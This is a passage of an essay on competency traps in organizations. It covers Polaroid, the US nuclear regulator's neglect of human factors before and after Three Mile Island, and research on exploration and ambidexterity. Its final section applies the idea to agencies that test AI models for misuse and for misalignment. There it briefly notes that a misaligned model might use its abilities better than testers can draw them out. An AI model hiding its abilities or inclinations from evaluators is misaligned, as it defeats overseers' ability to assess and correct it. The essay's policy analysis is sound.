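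The management scholar Clayton Christensen explained such failures differently, drawing mainly on the makers of computer disk drives. He argued that well-run firms listen to their best customers, who at first have no use for the new product. His explanation does not fit Kasper, whose customers were complaining about the problem it needed to fix. It fits Polaroid somewhat better, since few people who bought instant cameras for parties in 1993 were asking for a digital one. But the dispute inside Polaroid, as Gavetti describes it, was about where the profit would come from, not about what customers wanted.

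### Companies that survived

Both studies also use cases that make failure look more likely than it is. Henderson and Clark picked the aligner industry partly because it offered several examples of what they wanted to study. But they covered the industry's winners as well as its losers, and Canon kept selling scanners and steppers after it lost the lead. Tripsas and Gavetti could not have chosen Polaroid because of its bankruptcy, which came a year after they published, but its digital business was already doing badly. Neither study can show how many companies held equally firm beliefs and prospered. Polaroid itself did so for about thirty years, with sales growing by 23 percent a year.

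O'Reilly and Tushman contrast well-known failures such as Polaroid with a list of companies, on average 105 years old, that began in a different industry or technology from the one they compete in today. They also cite Tripsas's history of Mergenthaler Linotype, a typesetting-machine maker founded in 1886 that survived three technological revolutions. A list of survivors has the opposite bias from a list of failures, but it shows that companies with long, successful histories can survive such changes.

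The usual example of a photography company that adapted is Fujifilm, which lost its film market as Kodak and Polaroid did. It sold digital cameras, but it also used what it knew about chemicals and thin coatings to make medicines, cosmetics and materials for flat screens. Much of its old skill proved useful once its managers stopped assuming it was for making film. Fujifilm was also much larger than Polaroid and already had other businesses, so it could survive its managers being wrong about one of them.

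## American nuclear regulators before and after Three Mile Island

Kasper and Polaroid lost ground to competitors who had found something better. A public regulator usually has no competitors, so it may not discover what it has missed until there is an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found out on 28 March 1979, when a reactor's core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The agency and its predecessor had spent years studying what would happen if the largest pipe in a reactor broke. The accident instead began with a minor fault and a stuck valve, and it became serious because the operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water.

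### A large break and a small leak

The reactor at Three Mile Island used water under high pressure to carry heat away from its fuel. Shutting down such a reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so the fuel has to stay covered with water. Engineers call an escape of this water a loss-of-coolant accident.

In a large-break loss-of-coolant accident, the biggest pipe snaps in two and most of the water escapes in well under a minute. Tanks and pumps then have to flood the fuel automatically, because no operator could react in time. Safety depends on the equipment, and engineers can calculate whether it will work.

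The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until the NRC took over in January 1975, made a large pipe break the central case in its rules on emergency cooling. After long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, it required companies to show by calculation, among other things, that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F. The government built a reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), to check such calculations. LOFT ran its first large-break test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, less than four months before Three Mile Island.

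Regulators assumed that a plant able to survive the largest break could also survive a smaller one. This was roughly true of the pumps, which could replace water faster than a small leak let it out. But operators have nothing to decide in the first minutes of a large break, while a small leak can last for hours, long enough for them to turn the pumps down.

At about four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let some of it out, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. The operators thought it had shut because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal to close it.

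The emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later. The operators had no instrument that showed how much water was in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that holds a cushion of steam to control the pressure. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank, and water surged up towards the opening, so the level in the tank rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, and in less than five minutes they cut the emergency pumps back. The leak continued until someone closed a backup valve about two hours and twenty minutes into the accident. Roughly half the fuel melted, although the building around the reactor kept most of the radioactive material in.

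### What people knew beforehand

Three and a half years before Three Mile Island, the NRC published a study that pointed to this kind of accident. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. His team broke each possible accident into a chain of failures and estimated the probability of each link, a method now called probabilistic risk assessment. For a reactor cooled by pressurized water, they found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than large breaks, and that human error mattered a great deal.

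The team estimated the chance of a large break at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and of the smallest class of leak at about 1 in 1,000. With about 70 reactors running, that works out to an average of about one large break every 140 years and one of these small leaks every 14 years.

The NRC had some reason to distrust these figures. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in September 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. But the Lewis group also thought the method sound enough to use, and it complained that the agency's research and rules did not give enough weight to small leaks and human error. The study's estimate pointed in the right direction, but Lewis still thought it was weak. When an NRC advisory panel discussed human reliability in 1988, he recalled checking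 the source of the study's figures and finding it "really not worth mentioning in public", according to the meeting transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Subcommittee* (1988).

On 24 September 1977, the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant also built by Babcock & Wilcox. The level in the pressurizer rose and the operators cut back the emergency pumps, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The Davis-Besse operators were luckier. Nothing was damaged, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes.

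Investigators later found that several people had understood the danger.

| Who | When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority | 1977–78 | In a very small leak, the pressurizer level could mislead operators | Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in 1978 but issued no new instructions before the accident |
| NRC staff who reviewed reactor designs | January 1978 | Operators might cut back the pumps because the level looked high | The memo stayed inside the NRC |
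| Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | February 1978 | Operators needed clear instructions on when to leave the pumps running | Two departments were still discussing it in March 1979 |
| James Creswell, an NRC inspector | 1978–79 | The NRC had not dealt with the safety problems raised by Davis-Besse | He took his concerns to two commissioners six days before the accident |

This table makes the warnings look more obvious than they were. Utilities sent the NRC thousands of reports of minor events, and the investigators who reviewed them after the accident already knew which ones mattered. Still, a short letter telling operators to keep the pumps on would have taken almost no effort.

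### What the inquiries found

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had left the emergency cooling on, but it blamed the operators less than the organizations behind them. Regulators and companies had studied large breaks thoroughly but neglected slower accidents, in which small faults combine and people have to work out what is happening. The manufacturer's training simulator could not reproduce the conditions the operators faced.

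Kemeny later gave one reason the training was so poor. A manufacturer's head of training had proudly told the commission that his most important improvement was to bar engineers from teaching operators, because engineers "can't talk so that people can understand them". According to MIT Technology Review, Kemeny called the situation one of the most horrendous "people problems" the commission had encountered.

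The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reached much the same view in January 1980. It judged that the main deficiencies in reactor safety lay in management rather than hardware. It also criticized the neglect of human factors, the field concerned with fitting equipment, procedures and organizations to the people who use them. An NRC staff paper on the accident (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979) quotes a report in which the consulting firm Essex said the industry's written procedures had "not progressed out of the stone age".

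The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed eight investigations of the accident. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) reports that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important, given its strategy. On this account, the NRC's main failure was misjudging which deficiencies were important.

### A competency trap or something else

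The neglect of operators before 1979 fits the law of the instrument better than it fits a competency trap. The NRC had hardly tried human-factors work, so it had no poor early results to discourage it. Its engineers saw reactor safety as a question about equipment. Years without a disaster probably also made them too confident, as Levinthal and March suggest of nuclear safety engineers in general.

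Another possible explanation is that regulators still favored the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the Kemeny Commission believed that some of the promotional attitude survived in the NRC. That attitude might explain why an agency would avoid expensive new requirements, but it explains less well why nobody sent a cheap letter about the pumps, since the industry had more to lose from an accident than anyone. Perhaps officials feared that admitting one instrument was confusing would raise questions about every control room, but the handling of the warnings looks more like inattention than suppression.

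Thin staffing helps explain why the Davis-Besse reports got so little attention, because before the accident the NRC had no office whose main job was to learn from events at working plants. It explains less about priorities, since a government that could afford a test reactor for large pipe breaks could presumably also have afforded a few psychologists.

Legal habit seems the best of these explanations. Companies had to meet the emergency-cooling rules to get a license, and opponents of a plant could challenge their calculations at a hearing. Regulatory staff therefore spent years refining their knowledge of large breaks, but got no comparable practice in thinking about operators. Because the routine began as a legal requirement and staff then got better at it with practice, legal habit and a competency trap each explain part of what happened.

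The NRC had also long believed, as a matter of principle, that it should regulate "power plants not people", according to *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment* (Wellock, 2021), a history of the agency's work on organizations. Officials feared that if they interfered in how a company ran its business, the company would stop feeling responsible for safety. This is a reasonable worry, and learning more psychology would not by itself remove it.

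### Acquiring the missing expertise

The accident led the NRC to hire kinds of specialists it had previously done without. It created a Division of Human Factors Safety in the office that licensed reactors, and its research office set up a human-factors branch in 1981. The NRC also created an office to analyze operating experience and appointed Michelson, whose warning had gone unheeded, to direct it.

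The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had few specialists of its own, so it also asked outsiders what it needed. Hopkins, Snyder and colleagues (1982), in *Critical Human Factors Issues in Nuclear Power Regulation*, set out a long-range plan for the agency. The Human Factors Society, the field's professional society, had chosen the group that wrote it. The NRC issued its own plan in July 1983, and according to the foreword to a revised edition, the new division was responsible for keeping it up to date. The plan had seven parts, beginning with staffing, training and licensing examinations, according to the NRC's *Human Factors Issues*. In an NRC transcript from the same period, advisers are preparing to discuss whether the agency should pay universities to train more specialists.

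The industry also built expertise. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares lessons among them. INPO could send experienced people into a plant and talk frankly to its managers, with less fear of crossing the line between regulation and management. But it kept much of what it learned private. In 1988 a panel of outside experts complained in the National Academies' *Research Methodology and Management* that INPO seldom let researchers see its work on performance indicators.

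The NRC came to depend on this arrangement for overseeing the training of plant staff. A law passed at the end of 1982 required the agency to issue regulations or other guidance on that training. NRC staff drafted proposed rules in 1984, but in March 1985 the commissioners instead issued a policy statement that relied on the training programs INPO was accrediting. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the law required binding rules, and the NRC issued a training rule in 1993. Relying on INPO gave operators better training sooner than the NRC could probably have arranged by itself, but it also left the NRC with less practice at judging training.

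### The research that stopped in 1985

By 1985 the new research program was almost gone. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on NRC Research Programs on Human Factors* (1993), Themis Speis, deputy director of the research office, gave the official reasons as limited budgets and the completion of several projects. From 1985 to 1987 the office kept only its work on human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make particular errors.

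*Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research*, published by the National Academies in 1986, describes a steadily falling NRC research budget and plans to close every large American facility for experiments on current reactors. Human factors was not the only field to suffer, so the cut to its research is by itself poor evidence of a competency trap.

The NRC's choice of which research to keep is better evidence. Human reliability analysis produced numbers that engineers could put into a probabilistic risk assessment, a method the agency was using more and more, while research into why operators become confused, or how managers affect safety, did not. When the advisory panel met on 28 March 1988, nine years after the accident, panel member David Ward complained that some commissioners had believed the agency still had a human-factors program in those years because the risk work was continuing. He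 estimated that the NRC had spent several hundred million dollars on risk-assessment research over fifteen years and perhaps $20 million on human factors.

Michelson, by then a member of the same panel, pointed out that the risk method could also control the budget. If a risk assessment showed that something was not a problem, he said, "you don't get money for it". He also thought the agency lacked good numbers on human reliability to put into the assessments. Assessments based on poor human reliability data could therefore help to decide whether research on the subject was funded. Lewis replied that an assessment that failed to reflect other evidence was simply a poor one, but a poor assessment could still lead to a project losing its funding.

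This second episode comes closer to a competency trap, because the NRC had tried the new work and could compare it with the old. Engineers had decades of practice with equipment and could usually say what a study was for, while the human-factors researchers had had about four years. From the researchers' side, the episode also resembles a failure trap, since the agency dropped their work before it had much chance to mature.

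The NRC kept some of its human-factors specialists. Ward noted that the licensing office had continued its human-factors work throughout, and a manager there counted about nine professionals in 1988, after some colleagues had moved to the research office and others had left the agency.

### The attempt to rebuild

The commissioners seem to have soon had second thoughts. On 19 December 1985, the year the research ended, they told their staff to commission a study of what human-factors research the country's nuclear industry needed. The National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, assembled fourteen experts under the psychologist Neville Moray and delivered its report in February 1988.

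In *Human Factors Research and Nuclear Safety*, published by the National Academies, a panel described Three Mile Island as a "fundamental surprise", one that people cannot deal with using what they already know. The panel credited the industry and the NRC with real improvements in training, procedures and control rooms. But it thought both had then come to treat the accident as an ordinary surprise and had applied "purely technical solutions to human problems", as one might expect in a strong engineering culture. Redesigning a control panel is the kind of human-factors work that engineers find easiest to accept, but it does not stop a manager from punishing operators who report mistakes.

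Moray told the commissioners that knobs, dials and panel layout needed no further research, because designers could look up the answers. The remaining problems, which included maintenance and management, were harder. He said that Three Mile Island had been partly a maintenance failure and partly a management failure.

The panel also found that the NRC had trouble keeping track of its own work. Staff needed a great deal of time and effort to produce a complete list of the agency's human-factors reports when the panel asked for one. Most research in the industry consisted of single studies meant to settle a question for good, and few of the NRC's published reports described true experiments. The panel wanted continuity, a qualified person in charge of the branch, and a broader program that included human reliability analysis as one part, instead of the other way round. It warned that experts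 also needed access to simulators, plants and operators, which money alone would not provide.

Hiring was likely to be difficult. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on NAS Human Factor Recommendations* (1988), Moray said that the agency had once had a number of very good people, who were now "scattered to the winds". Their successors would know that the NRC had closed the program once, so he urged the commissioners to make a firm public commitment. If the regulator ignored human factors, a utility would conclude that it could ignore them too.

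The agency had already begun to rebuild in 1987. The table uses the dates, staffing and budgets that its officials gave in 1988 and 1993, without adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Human-factors work in the research office |
|---|---|
| 1981 | First branch set up |
| 1985 | Research stops, except for human reliability analysis |
| 1986–87 | Less than $1 million a year |
| 1987 | New branch set up |
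| 1988 | Eight professionals and about $3.3 million |
| 1993 | Ten project managers, with about $6 million a year expected later in the decade |

Only three of the eight professionals in 1988 had degrees in psychology or human factors, which Ward called "a little thin". Frank Coffman, who ran the branch, answered that formal education was a poor guide and that some leading experts had little of it. He may have been right about individuals, but an agency new to a field has trouble telling a self-taught expert from an engineer with an interest in the subject.

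Contractors did most of the work, and they kept assigning people with the old expertise. About half the money went to the national laboratories, which had done much of the government's research on reactor equipment. Brian Sheron, who ran the division, said he had started asking for the résumés of everyone assigned to human-factors contracts because he wanted qualified people, not "just recycled LOFT engineers". The Department of Energy, which owned the laboratories, sent him an angry letter.

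By 1993 most of the ten project managers had human-factors backgrounds, so the agency had become better at recognizing the expertise it needed. But it had narrowed what the experts could study. In 1988 Sheron guessed that between half and three-quarters of the research was done at the request of other NRC offices, and he wanted to use some of the rest for "looking under rocks" for unknown problems. In 1993 a senior research official told the commissioners that all of the research was done at the request of other offices.

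This made the research useful, and probably harder to cancel. But Lewis had warned five years earlier that the offices requesting research were not always the best judges of what they needed. One office had dropped a subject because it would not lead to a new requirement. A research program limited to questions regulators were already asking would probably not have found the pressurizer problem in 1977.

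### Davis-Besse again

Management was the hardest subject for the NRC to keep studying. After a series of mishaps in the 1980s, the agency paid scholars at national laboratories and a dozen universities to work out how much a plant's organization contributed to the risk of an accident. Speis told the commissioners in 1993 that the research had reached an impasse. The NRC had wanted to include management in a probabilistic risk assessment, and this was taking a great deal of money and effort. It had again asked researchers in a new field for results that its existing method could use.

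The NRC abandoned the research in the mid-1990s. Wellock attributes this to inconclusive results and resistance from the industry, so lack of practice is only part of the explanation. Perhaps nobody could have reliably quantified the effect of bad management. The agency then moved toward judging plants by measured performance and stopped assessing their managers directly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had trouble coordinating the human-factors work that remained. An internal committee published a plan in 1995, but the NRC's advisers called it more of a catalog of current activities than a plan because it lacked a systematic way to set priorities. The agency abolished the committee in 1997 (NRC, 1998).

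In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck open in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the water. The discovery raised questions about the company's attitude to safety, which the NRC had stopped trying to assess directly. The agency revised its oversight program to include judgments about safety culture, drawing on the research it had abandoned. Wellock concludes that the program became stable only after the agency had incorporated this expertise.

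The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore started hiring human-factors specialists only after an accident, and it took a near miss for the agency to return to what some of them had found. It kept its expertise most reliably where routine work called for it. The NRC's *Human Factors* page describes staff who review control-room designs and do related research, with detailed manuals to guide them. Every new control room needs a review, so these specialists get regular practice and their managers can see why they are needed. License applications do not create the same regular need for experts on management culture, so an agency has to pay for that expertise during years when it seems to produce nothing.

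## Surveys and patent studies of many firms, and the separate-unit remedy

Researchers studied Polaroid and the NRC because something had gone badly wrong there. To find out how common the competency trap is, a researcher has to choose organizations without regard to how they turned out and follow them for years.

Counts of surviving firms suggest that large firms seldom stay large, but they are poor evidence of a competency trap, because a company can leave a list of the largest firms when a rival buys it or others grow faster. *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2008) cites a study in which only 28 of 266 leading American manufacturers stayed on the list of the largest from 1917 to 1997. It also cites an estimate that the life expectancy of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 90 years in 1935 to 15 in 2005.

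### How much large firms explore

Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, measured the balance between exploration and exploitation in 279 manufacturing and information technology firms from the 1989 S&P 500, which they followed to 2004. They collected 258,513 Reuters news items with a firm's name in the headline and used a program to count the words March had used to define the two terms. Words such as "search", "risk" and "innovation" counted as exploratory, and words such as "production", "efficiency" and "implementation" as exploitative. A firm's score for each year was the exploratory share of these words.

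They measured performance by Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their book value. It reflects both current earnings and the earnings investors expect later, so it suits a theory in which the returns from exploration come late.

Firms that mixed exploring with refining what they already knew did best, and around 80 percent of firms explored less than the best amount. The shortfall mattered mainly in industries that spend heavily on research. In industries that spend little on it, the mixture made little difference, so a firm could apparently keep refining what it already knew without doing much worse.

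For an industry with average research spending, the estimates imply this relation, where x is the exploratory share:

effect on Tobin's Q = 0.321x − 0.221x²

The effect is greatest when x is about 0.73. A firm that raised x from 0.4 to that level would gain about 0.02 in Tobin's Q, or two cents of market value for each dollar of book assets. Since about 84 percent of one year's Tobin's Q carries over to the next, the gain would build up to about 15 cents if the firm kept exploring at the new rate. The best share is almost the same in research-intensive industries, but firms there lose more market value when they miss it.

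The 80 percent figure depends on where the curve peaks, and the study does not locate the peak very precisely. The estimate that bends the curve down, −0.221, has a standard error of 0.132, so a curve that rose and then leveled off would fit nearly as well. The evidence that firms that explored little would gain from exploring more is stronger than the evidence that any firm explored too much.

Word counts are also a rough measure. Uotila and colleagues had people read 1,055 articles and classify the actions of 14 companies. The results had a correlation of 0.52 with the word-count scores, so the two methods shared only about a quarter of their variation. The program had to ignore "Internet Explorer" and "PlayStation", which would otherwise have counted as exploration. Journalists may also write more about innovation at companies that investors already admire, especially during a stock-market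 boom like the one in the late 1990s. The statistical method allows for some of this feedback, but probably not all.

### Process management and patents

Benner and Tushman (2002), in *Process Management and Technological Innovation*, tested whether process management, a kind of exploitation, drives out exploration. Process management programs, such as Six Sigma and ISO 9000, help a company standardize its routines and remove errors. Under ISO 9000, an outside body certifies that a company documents its processes and follows them. Benner and Tushman counted these certificates at paint and photography firms from 1980 to 1999. They compared the counts with the firms' patents, which they sorted by how much each built on knowledge the firm had used before.

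In photography, firms that gained more certificates produced significantly fewer patents that drew entirely on new knowledge, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine that interviewed Benner. Even patents that drew up to nearly 40 percent on old knowledge gave way to patents that drew on it for 80 percent or more. The drop in the number of exploratory patents matters because a lower share alone could have meant that firms were exploring as much as before and adding routine patents.

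The effect was similar but weaker in the paint industry, which needed new ideas less. Paint makers were mainly trying to cut costs and reduce solvents, while photography firms faced the change from film to digital. *Dynamic or static capabilities*, a later study of photography that looked at new products instead of patents, found that greater use of process management weakened firms' response to digital technology.

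Benner's explanation is that managers prefer measurable goals, and progress on a product that does not exist yet is hard to measure. A company can then get stuck being "very, very good at something you were good at yesterday". But the firms chose whether to seek ISO 9000 certificates. A firm under pressure to cut costs might have sought one and dropped its riskier research at the same time, without either causing the other. Some researchers also take the opposite view, that ISO 9000 improves the flow of information and makes firms more adaptable.

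The timing of success may also matter. *Great Vessels Take a Long Time to Mature*, published in *Organization Science*, simulates organizations that gradually get better at both exploiting and exploring, and that adjust their aspiration levels to their own past results and those of other organizations. In the simulation, early success can harm performance and survival more than later success, because skill at exploring takes a long time to develop. Presumably, an organization that meets its target early has less reason to finish acquiring that skill. This is a reason to look for the trap in young organizations, but a simulation cannot show that real ones fall into it.

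### A separate unit joined at the top

Tushman and O'Reilly propose the ambidextrous organization as a remedy. It keeps old and new work in separate units under one senior team. The new unit has its own staff, processes and culture, so it does not have to meet the established business's standards from the start. The senior managers can give it money, expertise and customers from the old unit. In the earlier example of two routines, one unit would keep earning 54 points while the other started at 30, and only the senior managers would have to tolerate the difference.

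O'Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovations by 15 business units in nine industries.

| How the company organized the attempt | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional team outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent unit without support | 4 | None |
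| Separate unit joined at the top | 15 | More than 90% |

The established business also held steady or improved in almost every case where the company used a separate unit joined to it at the senior management level. Its results often declined under the other arrangements.

These differences are too large to attribute to chance, but separation may not be the cause. The successful units had the attention of senior managers, which the unsupported units lacked by definition, and managers may have given that attention to the most promising projects. O'Reilly and Tushman also judged success by useful learning as well as sales, and they presumably knew how each company had organized its project when they judged it.

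Eight projects began under another arrangement and then moved to a separate unit connected to the rest of the company through senior management. Seven of them did much better afterwards. These improvements are weaker evidence for the separate unit than they seem, because companies tend to reorganize struggling projects, some of which would have recovered anyway. Three projects moved the other way, and two got much worse.

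Separate units had an advantage except when the new product was a direct substitute for an existing one, where the existing departments did just as well. These cases most resemble a competency trap, in which the better routine would replace the old one, so the evidence for separate units is weakest in the situation where an organization in the trap would most want to use them.

*USA Today* set up a separate online unit with little connection to the newspaper at the senior executive level. In 1995 its publisher, Tom Curley, appointed Lorraine Cichowski to start an online news service, and she hired outsiders and put them on a different floor from the newspaper. The service made a small profit but grew slowly. Other executives saw it as a competitor and did little to help, the newspaper took most of the available money, and talented staff left. Cichowski wanted to spin the service off completely.

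Curley decided instead that the newspaper, the website and a new television operation should share stories but remain separate units. Their heads began meeting every day, and executives received bonuses for growth across all three units instead of for their own unit's results. Curley also replaced the head of the website and dismissed 40 percent of his executive team. *USA Today* went on to make $60 million during the internet collapse, when other newspapers' profits plunged. The story suggests that a separate unit needs colleagues with a reason to help it, although such a large change in staff might have helped under any structure.

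### Budgets, recruits, targets and taking turns

With a protected budget, new work doesn't have to compete with old work in every funding round. In 1991 Ciba Vision, a contact-lens maker far behind Johnson & Johnson, canceled dozens of small projects on conventional lenses. It gave its entire corporate research budget to six projects that were more ambitious, whose leaders all reported to one vice president. The conventional business kept making small improvements, and its earnings paid for some of the new lenses. Annual sales rose from about $300 million to more than $1 billion in ten years. The company also gave each project its own unit and changed how it paid managers, so nobody can say how much the budget contributed to the growth.

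Outside recruits may bring correct beliefs that the organization lacks, like the newcomers in March's simulation, but they can do little without support, as Cichowski's recruits found.

Higher profit targets can backfire, as they may have at Polaroid, so a company might set a target for exploration itself. At General Electric, executives' bonuses depended partly on meeting goals for generating ideas. Benner warns that a company that judges its innovation by the number of patent applications may get more patents but less important ones.

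Another approach is to take turns, with the whole organization exploring for a time and then exploiting. Gupta, Smith and Shalley (2006), in *The interplay between exploration and exploitation*, call this punctuated equilibrium and treat it as the main alternative to ambidexterity. It might suit an organization too small to staff two units, but skills can disappear between turns, as much of the NRC's human-factors expertise did after 1985. Benner also thinks that alternating between the two fails to balance them. Mathias, Mckenny and Crook (2018), in *Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation*, point out that researchers have included time in their studies in so many different ways that good evidence on timing is hard to assemble.

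A company can also leave the decision to its employees. A salesperson, for example, might decide whether to meet this month's quota from existing customers or cultivate new ones with slightly different needs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization* describes business units that take this approach, called contextual ambidexterity. *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity* (2004) reports that it was more common where managers combined demanding goals and discipline with support and trust, and that it was associated with better performance. The data came from 4,195 people, but the study compares business units, of which there were only 41.

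Separate units have the broadest support of these remedies. Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2019), in *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity*, combined 114 studies of 33,492 organizations and found that separate units help firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation. Small size is therefore a weaker reason to alternate between the two than it might seem. A better balance does not necessarily improve performance.

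### Does balance improve performance?

The average effect of ambidexterity on performance seems to be small. Junni and colleagues (2013), in *Organizational ambidexterity and performance*, combined the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis. Kerry and DeSimone (2019), in *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity*, give its overall estimate as a correlation of 0.06. If that is right, a firm with above-average ambidexterity has about a 52 percent chance of above-average performance, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

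Junni and colleagues found a stronger relation when studies used managers' own ratings of performance. A manager who is pleased with the company may rate both its innovation and its results highly, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. Studies that measured everything at one time also tended to find stronger effects, but it is hard to tell from them whether exploration made a firm successful or success funded exploration. The relation was also stronger outside manufacturing.

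Researchers who measure exploration and exploitation disagree on whether they are two ends of one scale or two separate quantities, a question Gupta and colleagues raise. An engineer who spends an afternoon on the old product can't spend it on the new one, which fits the single scale. But a firm can hire a second engineer, and what one engineer learns may help the other, which fits separate quantities. Chanda and McKelvey (2020), in *Back to the basics*, conclude that both views are acceptable under different assumptions.

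Suppose a survey scores firms from 1 to 7 on both exploration and exploitation. Researchers commonly calculate ambidexterity as the gap between the two scores (a smaller gap means more ambidexterity), their sum or their product, and the choice affects the results.

| Firm | Exploration | Exploitation | Gap | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
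| C | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Measured by the gap, firm A is as ambidextrous as firm B, even though it does little of either activity. Firm C ranks last by the gap and first by the sum, while firm B ranks first by the product. Kerry and DeSimone object to all three methods because each builds in an assumption about how the two activities are related. Uotila and colleagues' study has the same problem. They say they have shown a trade-off, but their score is a share, so exploration's share can rise only if exploitation's share falls.

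Kerry and DeSimone pooled 50 studies and estimated how much of the variation in performance exploration and exploitation explain jointly. The joint share was larger than the share either activity explained alone. This gives some support to the view that the two reinforce each other, but most studies in the field measure firms only once, so they cannot show this happening over time.

Other meta-analyses disagree about the size of the effect. *Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance* (2014) covers 117 studies and more than 21,000 firms, and reports strong effects on performance. The largest and most recent, *Ambidexterity and innovation* (Marin Idarraga, Hurtado González and colleagues, 2025), analyzes 1,034 correlations from 330 studies and challenges the assumption that exploration, exploitation or ambidexterity affects performance directly. Exploration and exploitation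 appear to help through the innovations they produce, but the analysis found no such path for ambidexterity. Balance is therefore doubtful as a goal in itself. Part of the problem may be the word "ambidexterity". In *Clarifying the distinctive contributions of ambidexterity to the field of organization studies*, Birkinshaw and Gupta (2013) warn that people have applied it to so many things that its meaning and measurement risk becoming unclear.

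The small average does not refute the theory of competency traps, because a firm's overall mix of old and new work is only indirect evidence of whether it is neglecting a particular better routine. The average also combines firms in fast-changing industries with firms that may have little to gain from exploring.

### From firms to public bodies

These studies deal mainly with companies. Wilden and colleagues found that research citing March has shifted from how organizations behave to innovation and firm performance. They also caution against generalizing across settings.

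The estimates of what exploration is worth apply least well to government agencies. An agency has no market value, so it cannot calculate a Tobin's Q or tell whether it explores too little, as 80 percent of the firms did. It may also lack the powers that the remedies require. Curley could dismiss executives who opposed the new plan, and Ciba Vision could cancel dozens of projects to pay for six. The head of an agency usually has to keep performing its legal duties, follow employment rules and work within a budget that a legislature can change every year.

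Benner's explanation applies better to agencies, because it requires only that managers prefer work they can measure. The NRC's choice of which human-factors research to keep in 1985 fits it. Agencies probably also differ from one another as industries do. An office that checks shop scales can refine the same tests for decades, while one that tests new AI models probably can't.

People in public bodies also cannot always tell whether their past work succeeded, a problem that Zollo (2005) studied in American bank mergers in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*. Managers may then judge their competence by how much experience they have. Zollo calls it a confidence trap when confidence grows faster than competence. Banc One, for example, had converted the computer systems of many banks it had bought. It relied on its usual routines at a Colorado subsidiary that was already changing systems, and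 a long period of instability followed.

In Zollo's sample of mergers, the current acquisition performed worse when managers thought their earlier ones had been more successful. The relation grew stronger as they gained experience. Luck alone does not explain this pattern, because it would make past and present results unrelated. But banks that were pleased with their record may have taken on harder mergers, which could explain it.

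A merger produces accounts that an outsider can check a few years later. An agency that exists to prevent rare accidents gets much less information about its own performance, so its confidence could exceed its competence for longer. In Zollo's study, the effect was significantly smaller where managers had more varied experience and where they had discussed and written down what they learned. An agency can usually do both within its existing powers, for instance by rotating inspectors among different kinds of plant and having them record the reasons for each judgment.

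## Testing AI for misuse and testing it for misalignment

Capability tests measure what an AI model can do when testers push it to do its best, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it works honestly when nobody seems to be checking. Capability tests reveal much of the danger from misuse, because a determined criminal will try to get a model to do everything it can. A misaligned model causes harm only if it is both able and inclined to, so an agency testing for misalignment needs both kinds of test.

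The argument that testing for misuse creates a competency trap has four premises:

1. Tests for misuse and security flaws give clear, quick results.
2. These tests compete with work on misalignment for people and money.
3. Work on misalignment needs different skills, and its results are slower and less certain.
4. Nothing forces the agency to notice the difference.

The argument depends on all four conditions. If the two kinds of work did not compete, an agency could do both. If they needed the same skills, practicing one would make the agency better at the other. If something forced the agency to notice the difference, it might change course, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island.

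### Who makes this argument

Several authors defend parts of this view. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) comes closest to defending all of it. The paper argues that testers assessing misuse have a demanding but clear standard, which is to find every dangerous use an attacker could find. Testers assessing misalignment have no such standard, because a misaligned system might use its abilities better than testers can bring them out, and nobody has even a theoretical method for measuring what such a system is inclined to do.

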